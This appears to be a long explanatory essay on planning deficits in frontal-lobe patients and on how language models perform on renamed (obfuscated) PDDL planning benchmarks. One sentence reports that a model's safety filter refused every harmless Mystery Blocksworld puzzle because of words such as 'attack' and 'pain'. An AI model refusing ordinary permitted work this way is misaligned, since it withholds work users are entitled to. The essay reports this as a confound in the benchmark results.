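In the Six Elements Test, the patient has 15 minutes to score as highly as possible on six tasks, which come in two sets of three. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version with two rounds each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation, and a rule about switching between them. Its score depends on how many of the six tasks the patient attempts without breaking the rules. An equal split gives each task two and a half minutes, so the patient may have to leave a task that is going well.

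The Multiple Errands Test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. The patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and find the information they needed to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests. They typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out explanations based on poor memory or lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in the situation reminded them of it.

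Most psychological tests provide such signals constantly. The examiner introduces each problem, says when to start and often says when to stop. In the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests, patients had the rules on a card in front of them, so they did not have to remember them. But Shallice and Cipolotti point out that patients had no cue for when to switch tasks. A patient doing arithmetic would see the next sum on the page, a cue to continue, but nothing to remind them of the pictures they still had to work on. Patients also had to choose the order of the tasks and keep track of the time.

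These tests mainly remove cues. Arithmetic and buying bread are familiar tasks, although combining several of them under unusual rules is new. The patients had also done well on intelligence tests, which contain unfamiliar problems, so novelty alone doesn't explain their failure well. They were more like the agent that has to file a report on Friday without a reminder.

A simpler experiment tested little besides the ability to act unprompted. Volle and colleagues (2011) asked 45 patients with brain damage to press the space bar every 30 seconds while doing another task, and let them use a stopwatch. Eight patients with damage in area 10, which covers the frontal pole, pressed it every 48 seconds on average, compared with every 32 seconds for the other patients. The eight performed normally on control tasks that did not involve time. Pressing a key takes almost no planning, so unfamiliar actions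 can't explain the delay.

Patients sometimes fail to act even when they are given a cue. Chau and colleagues describe a patient, Z.P., who was supposed to respond whenever a particular target appeared during another task. He could repeat the instructions accurately, but he missed this cue more often than healthy people did. Shallice and Burgess's explanation for their three patients does not easily cover this case.

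Three patients are also too few to show how common the problem is. Daniel Tranel and colleagues, in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, gave close adaptations of both tests to four groups:

- 9 patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex
- 8 patients with prefrontal damage elsewhere
- 17 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex
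- 20 healthy people

During the Six Elements Test, the examiner left the room and watched through a one-way window, so the participants could not look to anyone for hints. The nine patients attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks, compared with 4.9 for the healthy people. This gap was not statistically significant, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed a real difference.

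The results of the Multiple Errands Test were clearer. The test took place in a shopping mall in Iowa and had 11 tasks, including six purchases and four pieces of information to find. The healthy participants did not know the area, so they had no advantage over the patients, most of whom came from elsewhere. The nine patients made more errors than the healthy participants and the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, but not significantly more than the eight patients with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. Tranel and colleagues' results therefore support a link between prefrontal damage and trouble with errands, but are weaker evidence that one particular part of the prefrontal cortex is responsible.

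The groups of patients did not differ significantly on the conventional tests, so the test in the mall revealed a difference that those tests had missed. But Tranel and colleagues found the new tests slow and laborious, and doubted that they added enough to a diagnosis to belong in standard assessments.

### A familiar town

*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews the case of LG, which provides the most direct evidence that a reminder can restore performance. LG was a 56-year-old man with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex after a blood vessel burst. A researcher asked him to find his way from the centre of his home town to his workplace. He set off correctly, then turned a corner and headed for a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he got there,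 he could say where he should have been.

LG found his way much better when the researcher frequently reminded him to think of his destination, so he still had the knowledge and skill to get there. Laboratory tests supported this result.

The task removed a cue, because normally nobody reminded LG where he was going, but it took place in a town he knew. His long experience of the old route was probably part of the problem. In Norman and Shallice's terms, a familiar corner could have triggered the schema for the old route while the supervisory system failed to support the new one, much as the driver in the example might go to work instead of the dentist.

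McCormick and colleagues suggest that LG may have been unable to remind himself of the goal at critical points, or unable to suppress a route that used to be right. The success of the reminders fits both explanations, because thinking of the new goal could also help him suppress the old route. A researcher could distinguish them by testing LG in a town where he had no old route to follow. If he still drifted off course, the failure to remind himself would be the better explanation.

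An illness had damaged the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, of a London taxi driver known as TT. In a virtual version of central London, he drove well as long as he could keep to the main roads, but he got lost when the route required smaller ones. His difficulty was with the route itself, whereas LG could find the way once he had the goal in mind. A navigation score that only recorded whether each man arrived would not distinguish between these failures.

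A harness that keeps repeating the goal gives an AI agent the same kind of help LG received and could hide the same kind of failure.

### An open brief

In 2000 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect, PF, who had a tumour over the right frontal lobe. Goel gives a first-hand account in *Creative brains* (2014). PF had trained at Yale. He was articulate, his memory was excellent and, according to Shallice and Cipolotti, his IQ was 125. He could still use the basic skills of his profession but could no longer work as an architect, and in his mid-fifties he was living with his mother again.

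The researchers asked him to redesign their laboratory and to think aloud while he worked. Another architect of similar age and education did the same task. The second architect began with abstract questions, such as how people would move around the laboratory and which spaces would be permanent. He developed one idea through several sketches, tried changing the centre of the room, rejected the change and went back to an earlier version. Then he worked out the details.

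PF drew the existing laboratory from memory as accurately as the other architect did. He then immediately began arranging furniture. His first design idea came two-thirds of the way through the session. His three early sketches were barely related, and he never got to working out the details. He knew something was wrong, and said he had "three or four contradictory directions" and nothing to anchor them.

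Goel distinguishes two kinds of step in design. A vertical step makes an idea more detailed, as when an architect decides exactly where the doors will go. A lateral step turns an idea into a somewhat different one. In Goel's view, PF could no longer take lateral steps because he thought in precise, concrete terms too early.

Of these cases, PF's task comes closest to removing both familiarity and cues, although it removed neither completely. He had designed buildings before, but he had no ready design for this laboratory. The researchers told him to redesign it but did not give him a sequence of steps, a fixed set of options or a way to recognise a finished solution. Because familiarity and cues were reduced together, we can't tell from his failure which reduction was responsible. The comparison with a single healthy architect is also weak, because two healthy architects might work very differently.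 PF's earlier career and his own description of how he used to work make it more likely that the change was real.

Group studies suggest that he was not an isolated case. Chau and colleagues describe 18 patients with frontal-pole damage who generally did normally on a well-structured tower puzzle but planned poorly when they had to arrange a trip for an imaginary couple. In a similar task described by Goel, the couple had a week in Italy, $3,500 and different interests. The experimenter made sure beforehand that everyone understood the task and could find the information they needed, and there was no time limit. Patients with right prefrontal damage still settled on specific arrangements too soon, and their plans were worse than those of healthy people, patients with left prefrontal damage and patients with damage further back.

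Most people have planned a trip, and this task had a clear goal and budget, but the trip could go in many directions and nothing indicated the next step. The tower puzzle had a limited set of moves and one exact arrangement to reach, and the 18 patients could generally manage it. In Shallice's 1982 study, the patients with left frontal damage had trouble even with an exact goal. The puzzles and injuries differed between the studies, so this is not a clean dissociation, but it suggests that people can lose the ability to work out a route to an exact goal separately from the ability to organise an open-ended task.

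## Whether novelty explains the patients' failures

The standard reading of these cases is that frontal patients keep their routines but cannot cope with novelty. Making a task less familiar should therefore harm their performance more than it harms healthy people's. Goel, Gossai and colleagues tested this in *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* (2023), with 56 Vietnam War veterans who had penetrating brain injuries and 14 matched healthy people.

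Everyone planned two trips, one using knowledge they already had and one using knowledge that was new to them. Scores were lower for the unfamiliar trip, but no group's scores fell more than another's. The eighteen veterans with damage to the right frontal pole are the patients described earlier who planned trips poorly but did normally on a tower puzzle. The unfamiliar trip did not measurably widen the gap between them and healthy people.

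The study compared the patients with only 14 healthy people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Defenders of Norman and Shallice's model could also reply that knowing a subject is different from having a routine for it. Someone who knows a country well still has to work out a new itinerary, so both trips may have needed the supervisory system. The result is good evidence that unfamiliar information was not the patients' main problem, but weaker evidence about how they would handle a trip they had taken many times.

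### Problems that need defining first

Goel and colleagues argue instead that the impaired veterans failed because they had trouble keeping their thinking abstract and went into concrete detail much more than the others did, which is a particular handicap when a problem is poorly defined. Reitman (1964) described problems by three parts: a start, a goal and the ways of getting from one to the other. A well-structured problem, such as the block puzzle, specifies all three. Goel, Grafman and colleagues (1997), in *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions*, give the example of designing a toy aeroplane, which specifies none. The designer has to decide what to make it from, how big it should be and whether it should fly.

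In the 1997 study, 10 patients with prefrontal damage and 10 healthy people helped an imaginary young couple with their finances. The couple wanted to balance their budget, buy a house within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. The participants thought aloud. Beforehand, the experimenter made sure that they could all find the relevant figures, and offered to do any calculations.

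From one sentence to the next, the patients worked much like everyone else. They proposed, evaluated and elaborated ideas in almost the same proportions. The differences were in the overall organisation:

| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Statements spent on defining the problem | 42% | 30% |
| Statements spent on final details | 7% | 18% |
| Goals acknowledged | 70% | 100% |
| Participants who considered raising the couple's income | 50% | 90% |

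The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how they divided their effort among the stages of solving the problem, including the final details. One patient noticed that housing was the couple's biggest expense, tried to eliminate it and mentioned a place that sold cheap tents.

All the patients had worked, saved money, bought or rented a home and raised children, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain their difficulty. But the task had no right answer and no official end, and the participants had to judge their own progress. Goel and colleagues concluded in 1997 that they did not need to assume a deficit in planning itself. They suggested four narrower problems: poor access to knowledge of how events usually unfold, difficulty generalising from particular cases, failure to switch between ways of thinking, and poor judgement about whether a plan is complete. Ten patients are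 too few to show which of these problems mattered most.

### When one task is simply harder

The veterans' normal tower scores and poor travel plans might only mean that planning a trip is harder than solving the tower puzzle. Suppose both tasks draw on a single mental resource. In invented numbers, healthy people have 100 units of it, the puzzle needs 40 and the trip needs 70. A patient left with 60 units after an injury could still solve the puzzle but would plan the trip poorly, even though the injury damaged nothing specific to planning trips.

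When patients fail one task but manage another, the result is a single dissociation. If other patients show the opposite pattern, the result is a double dissociation, and the objection is much weaker. In the example, anyone who can plan the trip has at least 70 units, more than enough for the puzzle. A patient who planned the trip well but failed the puzzle would therefore show that the tasks differ in more than how much of one resource they need. The difference might still be trivial, since someone who can't tell the coloured balls apart would also fail only the puzzle.

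Shallice's patients with left frontal damage did badly on the tower puzzle, which is only a hint of this opposite pattern because they were not also tested on planning a trip.

The comparison between routines and new activities faces the same objection, because new activities are usually harder. The opposite pattern would be losing routines while still being able to plan something new, and action disorganisation syndrome looks like a candidate. People with this syndrome make many mistakes in everyday activities such as preparing hot drinks, grooming and dressing, and these mistakes are not caused by a problem with movement. According to *Evolution of Cognitive Rehabilitation After Stroke* (2018), Schwartz and colleagues first described the syndrome, and their patients typically did things in the wrong order or chose the wrong objects.

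The argument needs a patient who has damaged routines but is good at planning. The definition of the syndrome doesn't imply good planning. *The tool in the brain* (2014) defines it as a reduced ability to put fixed chains of actions in order, and reports that researchers dispute the boundary between it and apraxia, a disorder of skilled action. *The complexity of the relationship between neuropsychological deficits and impairment* (2015) explains that some researchers trace the syndrome to damage in the right hemisphere or the frontal lobes. The syndrome may therefore overlap with the planning problems it is supposed to contrast with.

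*Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks* (2019) describes a patient who makes the overlap easier to see, a man studied by Humphreys and Forde whose damage was confined to the left frontal lobe. He added a few unnecessary steps to a routine task when related but irrelevant objects were present, and none when he had only the objects he needed. Humphreys and Forde suggested that schemas were competing for control. On that account, he could still carry out the routine but was poor at protecting it from distraction, much as Norman and Shallice would expect.

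The opposite pattern, in which a patient fails at routine tasks but can still plan new ones, may be hard to find even if the two abilities are separate. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system works through schemas, so a patient with damaged schemas would carry out new plans badly too. A tester could avoid this problem by asking only for the plan. A patient who cannot make tea but can write a good itinerary would be much better evidence than any of these cases.

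### What fluid intelligence explains

John Duncan, a neuroscientist in Cambridge, has proposed that many frontal deficits share one cause, a loss of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is of little help. Fluid intelligence contributes to almost every mental task, so a patient who loses some of it will do worse on tests that are supposed to measure separate abilities.

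This proposal also gives a way to test the standard reading. Psychologists measure fluid intelligence with unfamiliar puzzles, such as completing a series of geometric figures. If trouble with novelty caused all the patients' failures, patients should fail about as often as healthy people who are equally good at such puzzles.

Roca, Parr and colleagues made this comparison statistically in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010). In their first experiment, 44 frontal patients averaged 91 on a fluid intelligence test, compared with 104 for healthy people. The patients also made more errors when they had to discover a changing rule for sorting cards, averaging 12.9 compared with 8.0. Adjusting for fluid intelligence left no significant difference in card sorting. The same was true of a test of how many words people could produce beginning with a given letter,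 although the remaining difference only narrowly missed significance.

The results were different when Roca and colleagues gave some of the same patients the hotel task, a more lifelike relative of the Six Elements Test. Participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs, including compiling bills, sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers. They can't finish any of them, so they have to stop each one in time to try the others. A clock is available, but it is covered.

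An equal split gives each job three minutes, and the score is the total deviation from that split. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would go over by 12 minutes on that job and miss three minutes on each of the other four:

12 + (4 × 3) = 24 minutes

The patients' average deviation was about 9.7 minutes, compared with 5.3 for healthy people, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for fluid intelligence. If the test measured intelligence imperfectly, the adjustment could have missed part of intelligence's effect, but it should have missed at least as much for card sorting, because card sorting was more closely related to the test. The deficit on the Hayling test, in which patients complete sentences with unrelated words, also remained after adjustment.

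*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with a shorter version of the hotel task. The 32 patients, who had damage in various parts of the brain, also took a test of how hard it is to leave a task after becoming absorbed in it. They had to switch between judging pictures and judging words when a symbol changed slightly, after 4, 6 or 12 turns at the same task. Healthy people switched as quickly after 12 turns as after 4, but the patients took about two-thirds of a second longer. Fluid intelligence did not explain this difference either.

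Smith and colleagues found almost no relationship between the patients' scores on the different lifelike tests. If the patients had lost a single ability to organise their own activity, those who did worst on one test should have tended to do worst on the others. The most impaired patients also had damage in widely scattered places. The researchers concluded that complicated tasks combine so many processes that people can fail them for many different reasons.

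Researchers dispute Duncan's account of the simpler tests. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (2018) reports that frontal patients still produced fewer words than healthy people after adjustment for fluid intelligence. Researchers also disagree about the brain regions involved. Duncan links fluid intelligence to a network that includes frontal and parietal areas. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested 227 patients and found impairment only after frontal damage, especially on the right. Damage to Duncan's network made no difference to their scores. But none of these results suggests a larger role for fluid intelligence in the hotel task, which consists of ordinary office jobs.

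### How many moves ahead

A record of someone's moves can help show which part of planning went wrong, which a score alone cannot do. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) compared 10 patients who had damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex with 8 patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The same region was affected in LG, the man who headed for his old workplace.

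Each person played 40 games of Four-in-a-Row against computer opponents. Players take turns placing a piece on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The 10 patients were weaker players than both comparison groups.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model rates a position by features such as three pieces in a row, then explores the most promising moves first. The fit gives three estimates for each player:

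- how many moves ahead the player looks
- how well the player judges the value of different features
- how often the player overlooks a feature

The clearest difference was that the 10 patients overlooked features more often than either comparison group, so they missed chances to win or to block their opponent. They looked less far ahead than the other patients, but the difference from healthy people was not statistically significant. Their judgement of the features was not significantly worse. The study is therefore better evidence of oversights than of a failure to look ahead.

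Fluid intelligence probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of patients. Nearly all of them came from a larger sample in which patients with the two kinds of damage scored similarly on a standard fluid intelligence test. Novelty is not a convincing explanation either, because everyone had instructions, practice games and a clear goal before playing 40 rounds of the same game. A poorly defined problem can't be the cause here, although it may still explain the failures of the veterans, whose damage was in a different place.

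The same researchers also used a simpler test, in which people made two choices in a row to earn a reward. The groups did not differ, but even the healthy people showed no significant sign of planning, so the test can't show whether the patients had lost the ability to plan.

### A robot controller that does not look ahead

Tower puzzles may have a similar weakness. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) calls the Tower of London a typical task for studying planning, but a system can solve many problems of this kind without ever simulating a future move. One example is AICON (Active InterCONnect), a method for controlling robots. Its developers, Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues, explain in *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) that it repeatedly uses the current situation to identify which subgoal matters next.

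AICON chooses its moves using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in an action would reduce the distance to the goal. A move can reduce that distance directly, by putting a ball where it belongs, or indirectly, by clearing a space or removing a ball that blocks another. AICON calculates the gradient for each route and follows the steepest. In the earlier example with a red ball on top of a blue one, the steepest gradient may be the one for moving the red ball out of the way, although AICON does not simulate what happens next. When a problem needs a long chain of preparatory moves, the gradient becomes weaker and AICON tends to do worse.

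Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026), in *No Plan, Yet Human*, asked whether AICON and people find the same Tower of London problems hard. They had results on 24 problems from 155 healthy people, 51 people with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. To compare two rankings of difficulty, they used Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

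The 24 problems form 276 pairs. If AICON ranked 207 of these pairs as people did and 69 in the opposite order, τ would be (207 − 69) ÷ 276 = 0.5. The researchers adjusted AICON's two free settings on 22 problems and checked its ranking of the other two, repeating this with 120 different pairs held out.

AICON's ranking resembled the human one in all four groups. Migacev and colleagues compared AICON with a program that searches systematically through possible moves from both the start and the goal. The search program matched healthy people at least as well as AICON. AICON matched the three patient groups better, most clearly in the extra moves made by people with Parkinson's disease. An earlier paper on AICON had already noted that its failures resembled theirs, so the researchers had a reason to expect this match before they looked at the data.

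The search program was not a strong alternative to AICON, however. Migacev and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs that adjust how far they look ahead described healthy people best, while simple exhaustive search did poorly, but they did not compare any of the better programs with the patients. They also built some of the right order into AICON by making it prioritize the lowest positions on the pegs. The same problems can be hard for AICON and the patients for different reasons, so the match doesn't prove that people with Parkinson's disease have stopped looking ahead.

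AICON's success is better evidence about the puzzle than about the patients. AICON has also solved Blocksworld problems in close to the fewest possible moves, although it struggles when subgoals conflict. Goel and Grafman made a similar point about the Tower of Hanoi in 1995, arguing that looking ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it. Looking ahead is unnecessary because programs can carry out the strategies people use without searching several moves deep. They called it insufficient because the player still has to see the trick of moving a disk backwards, but this claim is less convincing, since a thorough enough search would include that move.

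The 18 veterans' normal tower scores therefore do not show that they could look ahead, because they may have reacted to each position as it came. If so, they may have done worse at travel planning because it required looking ahead, rather than because the problem was ill-structured. Tower problems with conflicting subgoals would help to separate these explanations. If the veterans failed only those tower problems, Goel and colleagues' account would be incomplete.

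### From patients to machines

Novelty is a poor explanation for much of what went wrong. Many of the failures came when patients had to define a problem, switch tasks or decide that a plan was finished, often with familiar material. Tests of AI agents should therefore vary these demands separately from familiarity. For example, an agent could plan a familiar trip and an unfamiliar one, each once from an exact list of requirements and once from a general request.

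The tower studies suggest also running a program without lookahead on the same tasks. If the program scores as well as the agent, the agent's success is little evidence of planning. Records of the agent's moves would help too, because an agent that overlooks a piece on the board needs a different remedy from one that sees the piece but doesn't consider the next move.

The patients are much less useful for predicting which of an agent's abilities will fail together. They were competent adults until injury or illness damaged part of the brain, whereas an agent has lost no abilities and may never have had a separate system for planning. Even among the patients, Smith and colleagues found that trouble with one lifelike task hardly predicted trouble with another, so a tester can't assume that an agent that fails a test like the hotel task will also plan a trip badly.

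## Planning problems with the meaningful words removed

Obfuscated planning problems give a language model a task much like the tower tests given to patients, except that the rules and goal are stated in unfamiliar words. The first models tested this way solved almost none of the problems. In a large 2026 comparison, the best model solved nearly as many problems with the meaningful words removed as with them in place.

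### A language for planning problems

Planning researchers usually write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Each problem has two files. The domain file lists the actions, each action's preconditions and effects, and the possible kinds of fact. The task file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. All Blocksworld puzzles can share one domain file, because only the blocks and their arrangement change.

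In PDDL, the action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The symbols ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks, and the effects that begin with "not" are the facts that the action removes. Here is the same action in the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, PlanBench's disguised version of the puzzle:

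```
(:action overcome
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
               (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
```

A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan by applying these rules. It finds the actions whose preconditions hold at the start, works out the state that each would produce, and continues from there until it reaches the goal. To decide which states to explore first, it may estimate how far each one is from the goal, for instance by calculating the distance as if actions never removed facts. At every step, the planner only checks whether two names are the same and doesn't use their meanings.

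Suppose r is a renaming that gives every name a different new one. Then, for any state s and any legal action a,

result(r(s), r(a)) = r(result(s, a))

Renaming and then acting gives the same result as acting and then renaming, so each plan for the original problem becomes a plan of the same length for the renamed one. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave a planner called Fast Downward 600 small Blocksworld problems written in ordinary words, in misleading words and as random strings. It solved all 600 in each version, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

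A validator checks plans in the same mechanical way. It carries out the actions one by one and rejects the plan, however sensible it sounds, if a precondition fails or the goal is not met at the end.

### Misleading words and random strings

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces this kind of renaming to Drew McDermott, who created a planning domain called Mystery by giving its actions and facts unrelated names. Mystery Blocksworld does the same with problems about stacking blocks. Its new names are arbitrary words whose usual meanings can mislead. The benchmark also has a version that uses random strings, in which "stack" becomes something like "j4gv801gnu2it0yj".

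Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer any of the Mystery Blocksworld problems because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the filter.

The choice of words also makes a large difference to models that do answer. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, on Blocksworld under many sets of names, and the model's accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent. It did worst when the new words shared a theme, such as gardening or a court case, and better when they were unrelated. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other names.

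*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to work out the state of a game after several moves. Performance dropped mildly overall when the meaningful words were replaced. Dictionary words that conflicted with the rules were the hardest replacements for the models, and random strings were the easiest.

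Random strings can also be the worst choice. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test in which agents must discover how to use tools, first used invented words such as "varmkey", and the model made up a fantasy game around them. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", the model lost track of what it was holding, tried to use objects that did not exist and solved none of 40 problems. *Lomekwi* ended up using single letters, which suggest nothing and are easy to copy.

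A low score with one set of replacement strings is therefore poor evidence about planning. If the model does much better when single letters are used instead, its difficulty was with the first strings, because single letters restore none of the lost meaning. Firestone recommends this kind of change when a test's format is unfair.

### Early failures and the first reasoning models

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench because earlier tests relied on common-sense tasks, which a model might solve by planning or by recalling what people usually do. Given one solved example, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 26 of 600 in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the problems by replacing their meaningful words. By September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on the ordinary problems, 62.6 per cent, but it solved only 5 of the 600 disguised ones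 (0.8 per cent).

In one experiment, GPT-4's prompt included the meaning of each disguised word and a suggestion to translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent of the problems. If the strange words had been its only difficulty, knowing their meanings should have brought its score close to its score on the ordinary problems. But translation added steps that models of that period could get wrong. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a model that replied to a disguised problem with the original Blocksworld actions, and in one case had the hand put down an object that was not in the problem.

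OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the format of the prompt when they introduced the random strings, so the second drop may not be due to the names alone. The model also struggled with longer problems, solving 23.6 per cent of 110 that had ordinary names but needed at least 20 steps.

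People make mistakes in Blocksworld too. A second paper titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 11 of 50 participants failed to produce a valid plan. These participants saw the ordinary names, so their results cannot show how much worse people would do with disguised names. That comparison is needed to show that the disguise affects models and people differently.

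### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The 2026 version of the paper covers newer models.

The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, for a total of 360. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes around a grid, Miconic, which involves delivering passengers by lift, and Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies. Every model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools. The validator VAL checked the plans,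 and any valid plan counted, however long.

For the obfuscated version, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. GPT-5 solved 205 problems with the original names and 152 with the random strings, a relative loss of 25.9 per cent.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
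| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner, which had 30 minutes for each task. When random strings replaced the names, Gemini came within three tasks of the planner's total, but the two did well on different kinds of task. Gemini solved 40 of these obfuscated Childsnack tasks to the planner's 23, but only 15 of the Rovers tasks, in which planetary rovers collect samples, to the planner's 31.

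Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss could be chance. It attempted each task only once, and a model will solve some problems on one attempt and miss them on another even with the same names. In Transport, a delivery domain, Gemini solved four more tasks with random strings than with ordinary names. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to dismiss as chance.

A model's overall ability does not determine how much it depends on meaningful words. GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary names, but only 10 more when random strings replaced those names. An employer comparing the two models on ordinary problems would overestimate GPT-5's advantage on problems in unfamiliar notation.

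The number of solved tasks also understates the effect of the obfuscation on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A model that runs out of tokens might have found a plan with a higher limit.

### Disguises that the model saw through

Replacing names with random strings leaves a problem's structure intact, so a model may still recognise it. If one thing can push another from square to square but never pull it, the problem is probably Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues looked through Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently identified four of the disguised domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile (in which robots paint a pattern on a floor). It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner (in which an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts).

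In the recognised domains, the model could have recalled a method that it had learned under the usual names. Recognition might then explain why it lost so little. The results for the two groups of domains do not support this:

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four recognised domains | 104 | 97 | 6.7% |
| Four unrecognised domains | 141 | 134 | 5.0% |

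The model lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in those it did not. Of the seven in unrecognised domains, four were in Childsnack and one was in each of the others. If recognition had protected the model, it should have lost many more tasks in the unrecognised domains than in the recognised ones.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not need to identify a domain to solve problems in it, but weaker evidence that the unrecognised domains were new to the model. All eight domains come from a published competition, so they may have been in its training data even though the tasks were new. The model could then have used a familiar method without writing down the domain's name. The researchers also did not control which domains the model recognised, and the domains differ in other ways. For example, the model solved all 45 Spanner tasks with ordinary names, so a ceiling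 effect could have hidden some loss there.

### Replacing the names a few at a time

A result from October 2026 looks much worse for language models. Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones:

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions with unmet preconditions. Its relative loss was (67.5 − 40) ÷ 67.5, or about 41 per cent, similar to DeepSeek-R1's.

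Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2024. It was limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used 65,536 on reasoning alone. The problems were also much smaller, with at most eight blocks. Debnath and colleagues do not extend their claim to the strongest models, and Corrêa and colleagues' results show that it would not hold for them. On far harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative drop in performance was about a seventh of Qwen's.

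Even for Qwen, the size of the effect is uncertain. With only 40 problems, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for its success rate are 52 to 80 per cent with ordinary names and 26 to 55 per cent with every name replaced. In another comparison, on separate sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 per cent of the disguised ones. Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this. The gradual renaming experiment is the better test because it used the same problems throughout, but the other result is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

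### Programs instead of plans

Qwen's errors were mostly in individual actions, so the model may have had a sound method that it could not carry out in the strange vocabulary. A tester could check this by having the model write its method as a program and then running the program.

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, used this arrangement, although their main aim was to build a better planner. Their language models read a domain's PDDL files and wrote Python programs for solving any problem in it. Some programs were policies, which choose the next action, and others were value functions, which guide a search by estimating how far a situation is from the goal. Each of three models wrote ten programs of each type for every domain, and the researchers kept whichever did best on ten small training problems. Surrounding software gave the policies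 only legal actions to choose from and replaced any illegal choice with a random legal one, so slips like Qwen's could not invalidate a plan.

The researchers then renamed everything with short labels, such as "o1" for a dog and "p2" for being at a place, and compared the programs on 90 test problems in each of ten domains. They counted a difference of at least three problems as a change:

| | Domains where meaningless names did better | Domains where they did worse |
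|---|---|---|
| Value functions | 3 | 2 |
| Policies | 1 | 2 |

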